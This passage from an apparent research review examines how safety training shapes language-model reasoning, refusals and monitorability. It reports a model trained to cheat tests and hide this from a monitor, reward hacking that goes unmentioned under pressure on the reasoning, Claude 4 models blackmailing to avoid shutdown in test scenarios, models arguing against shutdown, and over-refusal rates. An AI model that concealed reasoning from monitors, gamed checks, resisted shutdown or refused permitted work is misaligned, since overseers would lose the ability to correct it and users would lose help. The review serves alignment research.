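The findings are also limited by the models and behaviours tested. Ri and colleagues found the same early separation between refusals and compliant responses in five more models, but the largest had 32 billion parameters. They tested no frontier models and studied only refusal and compliance, not deception or multi-turn conversations.

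### Swapping and editing the reasoning

Testing whether the written reasoning decides the answer requires changing the reasoning while keeping the request the same. The best prompts for this are those the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Before the model writes anything, its internal state is the same on every attempt at a prompt, so that state can't explain why two attempts end differently. A researcher could take the reasoning from one attempt that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, then sample new answers after each. The reasoning decides the answer if the new answers match the outcome of the attempt the reasoning came from, but not if refusals are equally common in both sets.

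A more precise test is to change a single sentence of the reasoning. In the phone example, the researcher could change "She is 19, so an adult" to "She is 9, so a child" without changing the request. If the model's answer depends on its reasoning, the model should then help more often. If it refuses just as often, either the sentence doesn't affect the answer or the model discounted it because it contradicts the request. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher would also need to test edits that don't contradict anything.

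Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, ran a swap of this kind on code. They had trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass visible tests by cheating and to hide this from a monitor, then retrained it so that its reasoning would again be informative about its output. The share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Most of this gain came from the retrained model's new reasoning, which the cheating model would also have turned into correct code. Changing which model wrote the code after a given piece of reasoning had little effect. This is partly by design, since the retraining penalised changes in how the model turned reasoning into code, but the swap still shows that the cheating model's output depended on its written reasoning.

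Anwar and colleagues also measured how often a chain of thought contains a stretch that shifts the probability of the model's eventual answer by at least 10 percentage points. On hard science questions, 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought did. On a set of ethical judgements about everyday situations, the figure for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B was 15.0%, or 24.0% when the prompt contained a cue that favoured one answer. Both the model and the task differ, so this is only weak evidence that written reasoning matters less in ethical judgements. Many of these judgements may also have been easy for the model.

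### What safety training changes

If reasoning seldom changes the decision, training on more of it could make a model safer just by making it refuse more. Ri and colleagues applied six published training methods to their four models, and over-refusal rose in 21 of the 24 combinations. The table shows three of the methods on three of the models. ThinkSafe and RAPO were described earlier, and STAR-1 fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate.

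| Training | Qwen3-8B (%) | Phi-4-Reasoning (%) | GPT-OSS-20B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |

These results qualify the earlier finding that ThinkSafe makes small models safer with almost no extra refusals. That finding came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts are easy for these models. Before training, Qwen3-8B refused 1.1% of them but 6.4% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, one of the harder sets that Ri and colleagues used. A model trained on safety reasoning may correctly answer a question about how to "kill a Python process" and still refuse requests that are less obviously harmless.

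For Qwen3-8B, all three methods reduced harmful compliance by more than they increased over-refusal. This could mean better judgement, or just a stricter threshold in a model that initially complied with nearly everything. One pair of rates isn't enough to tell which. RAPO made the other two models worse on both measures, but it relies on how Qwen marks off its reasoning, so Ri and colleagues had to adapt it for those models.

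None of these training methods reliably made the models deliberate more. ThinkSafe and another method that uses a model's own reasoning left the first-token signal intact, and the models changed direction less often. STAR-1 and a related method, which use reasoning from elsewhere, weakened the signal, lowering its AUROC by 0.11, but the number of changes in direction that affected the answer stayed about the same.

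### Reasoning targets with no safety content

Training a model to reason about mathematics can weaken its refusals, even though the examples contain nothing harmful. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this reasoning-induced misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models and measured the share of responses to harmful requests that GPT-4.1 scored 3 or higher on a five-point harmfulness scale. This share rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points after training on plain calculations without written steps, and by about 5 points after training on GSM8K, a set of word problems with worked solutions.

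Training on the reasoning raised harmful responses by 5.27 points, but the mathematical wording alone or any further training might have caused this. As a control, Yan and colleagues used the same problems and trained the model to copy earlier text from the prompt instead of solving them. Harmful responses fell by 0.05 points, so the questions did not cause the increase.

The copying control gives weaker evidence about the effect of the reasoning itself. A language model already gives each copied token a high probability, so training on the copying targets may have done no damage because it hardly changed the weights. A better-matched control would use targets that are as hard to predict as the written reasoning but involve no reasoning.

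Another of their comparisons controls for more factors. GPT-4o-mini rewrote one set of worked solutions in two versions of similar length, one with lazy habits and one without. These habits included seeking confirmation of a first guess, relying on familiar shortcuts and following only part of the instructions. For Qwen3-4B, harmful responses rose by 22.2 points after training on the lazy version and fell by 5.7 points after training on the other. The lazy version was worse for seven of the eight models, although Mixtral-8x7B became much more harmful with either (up 36.0 and 29.2 points). Both versions have the same format and topic, so the difference lies in the style of reasoning. A model that learns to seek confirmation of its first guess may do the same with a harmful request.

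Reasoning can also weaken refusals without any further training. Yan and colleagues switched the thinking mode of four Qwen3 models on and off, and each gave more harmful responses with it on. The rate of harmful responses rose from 9.8% to 15.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 7.6% to 23.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Ri and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3-8B complies more when it thinks, and Yong and Bach give examples of models that reason their way out of refusing.

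With thinking off, a Qwen3 prompt still contains the markers for a block of reasoning, with nothing between them. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's internal states at this empty block differed between requests the model would refuse and requests it would answer, whereas the states within written reasoning overlapped. They also identified parts of the network that focus on the empty block, and disabling those parts weakened the internal refusal signal. So the format of the prompt seems to contribute to the refusal, much as the markers of the assistant's turn did for Claude Sonnet 4.

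### When training pressure falls on the reasoning

Reinforcement learning can score the answer without scoring the written reasoning. If the reward also depends on the content of the reasoning, the model can raise its reward either by behaving better or by no longer mentioning what it does.

This happened by accident in a small Google training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to get a high score without doing the task properly, also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

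If signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the scoring process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. The drop in mentions therefore came from the pressure on the reasoning text, not from reinforcement learning in general.

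Rewarding a model for shorter reasoning has a milder effect. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B this way and had a judge model rate, from 0 to 4, how complete and readable its reasoning was. On science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 over 200 training steps.

They also tried to push in the other direction, with a reward that is high when a piece of reasoning reveals which output will follow it. The model writes several pairs of reasoning and output for one prompt. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward for a pair is

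r = log p(output | prompt, its own reasoning) − log(average of p(output | prompt, reasoning) over all the pairs)

Suppose there are four pairs of reasoning and output, and one output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3) = log 3, or about 1.10. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reasoning provides no information about the output and the reward is zero. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor detects.

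In the model that had learned to cheat and hide it, this training raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. It also helped with a model not trained to hide anything. On HarmBench, a monitor that read part of that model's reasoning predicted whether the response would be safe with 70.2% balanced accuracy, up from 60.5%. These results come from deliberately built test cases and a small model, and the method has not yet been tested on a strong model that hides its reasoning without being trained to.

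Other parts of training also affect monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect signs that a model may be hard to monitor: how well it can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows. The first ability improves as the base model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, falls. Some architecture changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning.

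OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. It was more optimistic in March 2026, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little of this control. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

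The finding about model-generated data may matter for the choice of training target, because the reasoning used in deliberative alignment is model-generated. The better a model can reason without writing anything down, the less its answer has to depend on the written reasoning in its targets. Training on that reasoning could then teach the model to write careful reasoning while it reaches its answer through reasoning it doesn't write down.

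## Explaining the reasons in the answer, and teaching through documents

A developer can also put the reasons for a decision in the answer itself, where the user reads them. Anthropic tried this after finding that models in the Claude 4 family, its strongest in mid-2025, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training data as remedies.

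They mainly blame gaps in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of chats and had no examples of Claude using tools such as email. They argue that in unfamiliar settings, the model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction in which AIs behave badly. This explanation fits the results of a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

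### Declining with more and better reasons

The main measure is the misalignment rate, averaged over three honeypot evaluations, which are test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%.

Kutasov and colleagues first generated scenarios much like the tests, had Claude respond to them, and used a judge model to discard every transcript in which Claude misbehaved. Fine-tuning on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts, about 30 million tokens, cut the misbehaviour rate only to 15%, although every transcript showed the right decision.

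Kutasov and colleagues then added an instruction to the system prompt while Claude wrote its responses. The most effective version described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, admits uncertainty, opposes deception, and argues openly against rules it finds unjust but leaves the final decision to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, much as OpenAI deletes the rules in deliberative alignment, and again kept only transcripts with the right decision. Fine-tuning on these responses cut the rate to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results.

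Claude's hidden chain of thought was turned off in all these datasets, so the reasons appeared in the visible response. Reasons written before the decision could still influence it.

Two published excerpts show what the instruction changed. With it, Claude reasoned that altering performance data would falsify records, called the evaluation criteria flawed, and decided to object through proper channels. Without it, Claude wrote mostly about the task, a ship's damaged propeller, but still refused to sabotage a rival system because this "would compromise my integrity". Both responses gave a reason for refusing, so the drop from 15% to 3% probably reflects more and better ethical reasoning, rather than the addition of reasons where there had been none.

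### Advice for a user with a dilemma

Training on near-copies of a test can fix the tested behaviour without fixing the wider problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a "difficult advice" dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid wants to let automatic defences disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a threshold, explains why the people who run the grid need to be involved in the decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

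They made the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have, into sections.
2. They generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. Claude drafted a prompt for each situation.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and rewrote it, for instance to make it sound more like a real user.
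5. Claude wrote a response, with an added system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reviewed the transcript alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to follow that section as closely as possible.

The table compares the resulting models, including two for which Kutasov and colleagues left out a step.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate (%) |
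|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | – | 22 |
| Scenarios like the tests, right decision | 30 million | 15 |
| The same, with the best added instruction | 30 million | about 3 |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | about 1 |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1 |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | similar | 2 |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | similar | 19 |

The advice data achieved the same result as the honeypot dataset with one twenty-eighth of the tokens, even though Claude never has to act on its own in the advice data. It also produced the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the honeypot scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

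### Is it the explanation or the content?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. However, adding an instruction or rewriting a response can also change what Claude recommends, which facts it considers and how much it writes. The judge checked only that Claude had not misbehaved, so a response that ignored an opportunity for sabotage and one that reported it would both pass.

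The result without step 6 is evidence that format alone isn't the explanation. The responses from step 5 were already advice about ethical problems, written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so they almost certainly gave reasons. Step 6 mostly improved their content, and the misalignment rate fell from 19% to 1%.

To isolate the explanation, a researcher could take the final advice responses and make four versions of each:

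- the original response;
- the response with its reasons deleted;
- the response with its reasons replaced by equally long practical remarks;
- the response with its reasons moved after the recommendation.

The prompts and the wording of the recommendations would stay the same. If the misalignment rate stayed near 1% without the reasons, the better recommendations would explain the gain. If the rate rose when the reasons came after the recommendations, this would suggest the model needs them in its context when it decides. Kutasov and colleagues report no such experiment.

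*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports a small version of this experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with the final answer in a box, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. After training on the examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each training response began with "I always put my final answer in" a box, the rate was 94.5%, and it was 97.4% when they also removed the boxed answer from the loss.

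That sentence states a policy without giving a reason for it, so it is a weak stand-in for an explanation. A neutral sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set still produced 62.5%, and other filler sentences produced between 21.5% and 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. The filler may be a learned cue, as "Chicken" was in the earlier mathematics experiment. If so, about half of the apparent effect of stating the policy could come from having a fixed opening.

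They also trained a similar model to show concern for animals, using advice written by GPT-4.1. One version made the concern for animals explicit, and another gave the same recommendation for ordinary practical reasons. The model trained on the explicit version showed more concern on new prompts. This is close to the comparison Kutasov and colleagues lack. However, a judge scored how much concern for animals each response expressed, so a model that had learned to write about animal suffering could score well even if its recommendations were no different.

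The same method also strengthened an unwanted trait, as models trained on explicit reasons for staying in operation argued hardest against shutdown. Training on reasons can make a behaviour generalise whether or not it is desirable.

*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) kept the format of the training data the same and changed the content. Claude Opus 5 wrote two sets of about 18,000 advice transcripts and stories, one based on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. Lowet and Kurzeja then trained small add-ons for Qwen3.5-4B on each set. The add-ons trained on the constitution set improved the model's defence against disguised harmful requests, while those trained on the handbook set weakened it, so the thoughtful advice format did not make the model safer without the right content. The experiment does not show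 whether the same values would have worked as well in bare answers.

Models also copy surface patterns in their training data. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes adapting Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash. An early dataset contained many sensible requests for clarification, and the model learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". In another experiment, removing training responses that opened by validating the user's feelings reduced such openings from 26% to 20%, but the model's tendency to confirm users' delusions stayed about the same. Like Kutasov and colleagues, the researchers consider critique and rewriting the most important stage of making the data, though they didn't test this by removing that stage.

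### The same content as documents and as chat

Anthropic also taught Claude about its constitution through synthetic documents, which are model-written texts that resemble pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on these documents, then on a small amount of ordinary chat data so that it could hold a conversation.

To compare formats, they converted each set of documents into chats. Suppose a document explains that Claude won't help someone track an adult in secret. In the chat version, a user would ask Claude for its views on secret tracking, and Claude would answer with a lightly reworded copy of the document. Models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up fewer things about it than models trained on chats, whichever style of document was used. On open-ended questions about values,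 the models trained on documents did only slightly better.

Anthropic's explanation is that models learn most of their facts from documents during pretraining and mostly learn how to use those facts from chat. Training on a chat that contains a fact the model has never seen may teach it the fact, but may also teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about that topic. This would explain why documents had the largest advantage on recall and invention, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test it directly and say they don't fully understand the effect.

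The two versions contain nearly the same information, so this comparison is better evidence for an effect of format than most comparisons of documents and chat. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports a larger gap, with scores on a test of compassion for animals of 77% after training on documents and 40% after training on questions and answers. But the loss covered 5.12 million tokens in the documents and only 0.19 million in the chats, where it was computed only on the short answers. The documents' advantage also disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

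#### From knowing the values to acting on them

A model could recite its constitution without following it. Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. But these models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, so the correlation doesn't show that the knowledge changed their behaviour. Anthropic also found that models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

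Google DeepMind's early document-trained models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. In its final experiments, chat data improved results on all its safety tests, while documents improved results on most of them and often added to the effect of the chat data. These findings agree with Anthropic's view that documents are better for teaching facts and chat data helps more with behaviour.

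Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Midtraining*, tested whether documents need explicit reasoning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, either with a block of reasoning or with that block deleted. Both kinds reduced blackmail by about 18 percentage points on average compared with a model that saw only ordinary text, and the reasoning block made no lasting difference. They acknowledge that their reasoning text may not have been precise enough to teach anything extra. They also had no chat data with the same content, so they can't say whether documents worked better than chats.

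### Stories that narrate a decision

Stories can show how a character thinks and feels before it acts. A story about the phone request could describe an AI noticing a parent's fear, feeling pressure to help, and then remembering that the daughter is an adult. Kutasov and colleagues hoped such narration would teach the model what kind of character the assistant is and replace some of the expectations the model had learned from science fiction.

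One set of documents consisted of about 12,000 generated stories (30 million tokens) in which AI characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other misbehaviour in the honeypots by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories did not target those situations. With a large set of documents and an emphasis on positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was high because these models had received only a short round of general fine-tuning.

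It isn't clear that narrating the decision was responsible. Kutasov and colleagues say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. To find out, they could compare the original stories with versions that keep the same events but remove the characters' thoughts.

Stories can also pass on bad traits. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on very short stories in which helpful characters turned harmful after someone insulted them. After this training, the assistant also turned harmful when insulted in ordinary conversations.

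### Model spec midtraining

Midtraining comes between pretraining and the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic's model spec midtraining, which Chloe Li and others introduced in 2026, trains a model at this stage on documents about a specification, then fine-tunes it on responses that follow the specification.

The documents are meant to influence what the model learns from the later examples. If those examples show only refusals to help track people, the model could learn to respect adults' privacy or just to avoid questions about phones. A document that explains the privacy rule could make the model more likely to learn to respect privacy.

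Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this idea with an invented job of assigning crews to trading ships. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter.

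When the two principles later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both models had the same fine-tuning examples, so the documents determined what each model learned from them. But when 2% of the first model's examples (164 of them) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

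The responses in these examples were short, making up about 2% of texts of 300 to 1,200 tokens. That left room to state the choice of crew but hardly any to explain it. The result therefore shows how fragile teaching through documents is when the answers paired with them give little or no explanation, and it may not apply to Anthropic's recipe, where the answers include reasons.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Training on documents about the whole charter raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma-3-27B. The gains shrank when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone apply them. Explanation seems to work better alongside examples, and Kutasov and colleagues recommend using both.

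#### How well the effects last

Model spec midtraining, in which a model trains on documents about a specification before training on responses that follow it, may make a behaviour more durable. De la Fuente and Conmy gave further training on ordinary instructions to two released versions of Qwen3-32B, one made with this method and one trained only on the responses. At the worst point, the version without documents had lost 88% of its improvement on tests of harmful actions, and the version with documents had lost 39%. These figures come from a single run. Training on responses written by Claude had lowered Qwen's score on a science test, but mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions recovered most of the loss.

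Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents and high-quality chat data lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, a harder test of durability. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to that training also helped, even though Claude never needed the tools.

Results were different when the later training was reinforcement learning on other tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs behaving well, followed by reasoning training without any safety examples. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had reported promising results. OpenAI's model did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents but showed no clear gain on tests where it acted as an agent. On most of the chat tests,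 it did about as well as a model trained on documents about AIs behaving *badly*. The experiment doesn't test Anthropic's full recipe, because the documents about well-behaved AIs described fictional AIs rather than the model's own specification, and no demonstrations of the desired behaviour followed.

Cho and colleagues found that the reduction in blackmail persisted after later fine-tuning, but the improvements on tests with conflicting values or two turns of pressure did not. In Baines and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

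Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Although the company has applied the methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, it has no systematic evidence on how well the methods work as models grow, and other developers may get different results.

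## Self-critique, checking and confession

Much of the benefit of Anthropic's advice data came from having Claude review and rewrite its responses, though the training examples did not show the review. Anthropic had used this kind of self-critique since 2022. Developers have also trained models to write a critique when they respond to users, either before the answer, when it can still change what the user gets, or after it, when it can only disclose what the model did.

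### Critiques that only shape the data

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests that people had written to draw out harmful answers. In one, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful about its response, and it wrote that doing that would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the response, it advised against getting into the wifi for the same reasons.

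They repeated the critique and revision several times, each time drawing a principle at random from a list of about ten. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on each request x and its final revision r, with the loss

L = −log p(r | x)

This formula includes neither the draft nor the critique, even as context, so the trained model learns to give the revised answer at once. It never practises writing the harmful draft, but it doesn't learn to criticise drafts either. Deliberative alignment also deletes its rules before training, but it keeps the reasoning about them in the target.

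The critique affects training by changing the revision. Bai and colleagues found that revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first, though mainly in smaller models. The wifi revision also mentions privacy and legal trouble, which a stock refusal would leave out. The researchers wanted such explanations because their earlier assistant had learned to evade difficult questions. The assistant improved considerably in a second stage, reinforcement learning with a model judging pairs of responses against the principles, so its final scores don't measure the effect of the revisions alone.

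### Learning to write the critique

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, made the critique the target. The model reads a problem x and someone else's solution s, and learns to write a critique c:

L = −log p(c | x, s)

The solution only conditions the critique, a mask that *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) had already used.

Wang, Yue and Chen took 50,000 problems with solutions, mostly in mathematics, from educational websites and had GPT-4o write the critiques. GPT-4o marked about 56% of the solutions as correct. In the main tests, the trained models answered without writing a critique. The table gives their average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

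| Training target | DeepSeek-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| The original solutions | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Solutions GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own solutions | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the original solutions | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because the same teacher wrote both targets for questions from the same set. Models trained on critiques scored 3.5 to 11.8 points higher. Length explains little of this gain, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2% when the critiques were about as long as ordinary solutions. Critiques did better even though about 20% of a sample of 50 contained mistakes, such as a missed error or a correct step marked wrong.

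Wang and colleagues think that criticising solutions teaches a deeper understanding of the problems. Another possibility is that training on solutions overwrites the way these base models already solve problems, while training on critiques mostly leaves it alone. Training on the original solutions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 17 points, and adding 50,000 high-quality solutions to the critique data lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 57.1% to 54.8%. Both results fit the second explanation, but it doesn't account for the large gain over the base model from training on critiques. Training on critiques shuffled among the problems would help show which explanation is right.

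Learning to critique other solutions did not make the model good at checking its own. Wang and colleagues had it critique each of its solutions and try again if it found an error. On the MATH benchmark, it scored 0.6 to 1.7 points lower this way than when it answered directly with the same sampling randomness. It missed errors and rejected correct solutions.

### When a model learns to change nothing

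Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the revision step instead. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved a mathematics problem, was told that there might be an error, and wrote a second solution without knowing whether the first was right. They tried two kinds of supervised data drawn from the model's own output. One consisted of real attempts in which the model had corrected itself, and the other of artificial pairs in which a wrong solution was followed by a right one. The last two columns of the table give shares of all problems.

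| Training | First attempt correct (%) | Second attempt correct (%) | Wrong, then right (%) | Right, then wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Real corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Real corrections, plus cases where both attempts were right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Artificial pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Artificial pairs, plus cases where both attempts were right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
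| Reinforcement learning in two stages | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model trained only on examples that contain errors can learn to change right answers too, but adding examples in which a right answer stays right can teach it to leave every answer alone. In the fifth row, no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Supervised training mostly stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but hardly helped it correct wrong ones.

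Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the same collapse. Suppose a model makes two attempts at each problem and earns 1 point for each correct one. If it gets a training problem right the first time and then repeats its answer, it earns the maximum of 2 points, so the reward does not favour learning to correct errors.

Kumar and colleagues therefore began with a stage that rewards only the second attempt and uses a KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to the original model's. In the next stage, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus to the second:

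bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

With α = 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one earns a bonus of 2, and changing a right answer to a wrong one brings a penalty of 2. Leaving out the first stage cut the gain between attempts from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and leaving out the bonus cut it to 2.6. Even the full method corrected only 14.5% of wrong first answers.

The bonus could reward the model for making a mistake on purpose. If the model received credit for both attempts together, being wrong and then right would earn 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 points, while being right twice would earn only 2. There is no sign that this happened, as first attempts were equally accurate with and without the bonus.

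A second problem is that the mistakes in a fixed dataset stop resembling the model's own as training changes it. In a programming experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro, training on artificial pairs raised the model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But revising its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%. After reinforcement learning on its own attempts, revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. The reset token described earlier had a similar weakness after supervised training.

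Later work ties the critique more closely to the revision. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) generates several revisions from each critique and rewards the critique according to how those revisions compare with the original response. *Double-Checker* (2025) puts the draft, the critique and the revision in one training example. Each critique includes a verdict on whether the draft is correct. If it is, a fixed template replaces the revision, so the data also includes cases where no change is needed.

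### Answer-Then-Check

A disguised request can hide what the user wants, but an answer to it often makes the harm obvious. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* applies this idea in the format mentioned earlier, called Answer-Then-Check. The model summarises its planned answer in one to five sentences, checks that summary against safety policies, and then answers or refuses. The training target includes all three parts, but the user sees only the last.

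Most chat models won't write the harmful answers that such examples need, so the researchers got them from Dolphin, a model without safety training. Another model summarised them, and a third, given the relevant policy in its prompt, wrote the checks. The dataset has 80,426 examples: 12,412 plain harmful requests, 22,763 disguised harmful ones, 16,179 plain harmless ones and 29,072 harmless ones written to resemble disguised attacks.

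The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success is an average over plain harmful requests and seven kinds of attack, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard. WildJailbreak is an existing set of 262,000 safety examples without drafts or checks.

| Method | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68.7 | 7.1 | 78.0 |
| Llama Guard screens the finished answer | 24.2 | 7.3 | 77.7 |
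| Fine-tuning on WildJailbreak | 35.1 | 8.3 | 72.1 |
| Answer-Then-Check, fine-tuning | 10.5 | 5.5 | 75.5 |
| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 4.0 | 76.1 |

Llama Guard also supplied the safety reward in the last row, which could make that result look better than it is, but a different classifier found an even lower attack success rate of 0.7%.

#### How much comes from the format?

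In the most useful comparison, the researchers trained a model on the same requests but had it check only the request, without drafting an answer first. This was their version of deliberative alignment without its reinforcement learning. The model's average attack success rate across two attacks was 10.0%, compared with 6.7% for Answer-Then-Check, and over-refusal was about the same (7.6% and 7.1%). Writing a draft first therefore seems to help somewhat, but the model had most of the protection without it. The draft also adds content, because Dolphin's answers show the model what a harmful reply would contain.

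The full dataset includes examples made with three of the attacks used in the tests. In another ablation, the researchers kept only the 63,000 examples based on WildJailbreak requests, and attack success was 24.5%. Of the 24.6-point gap between WildJailbreak fine-tuning and the full method, 10.6 points therefore came with the new format and 14.0 with the additional kinds of attack. Against GPTFuzzer, an attack that evolves prompt templates, attack success was much higher after training on the smaller set than after training on WildJailbreak's own responses (30.7% compared with 1.0%).

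The model needed few examples to learn the format. On a shorter list of attacks, training on 500 examples cut the attack success rate from 51% to 11%, and training on the full set cut it to 6%. Over-refusal was 9% with 500 examples and 6% with the full set.

Checking before replying also lets the model give a better reply, whereas a filter can only block one. The training data paired 524 requests about self-harm with supportive responses. On new requests of this kind, judge models rated the trained models' responses above a plain refusal in 88% to 95% of comparisons.

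#### The cost of harmful drafts

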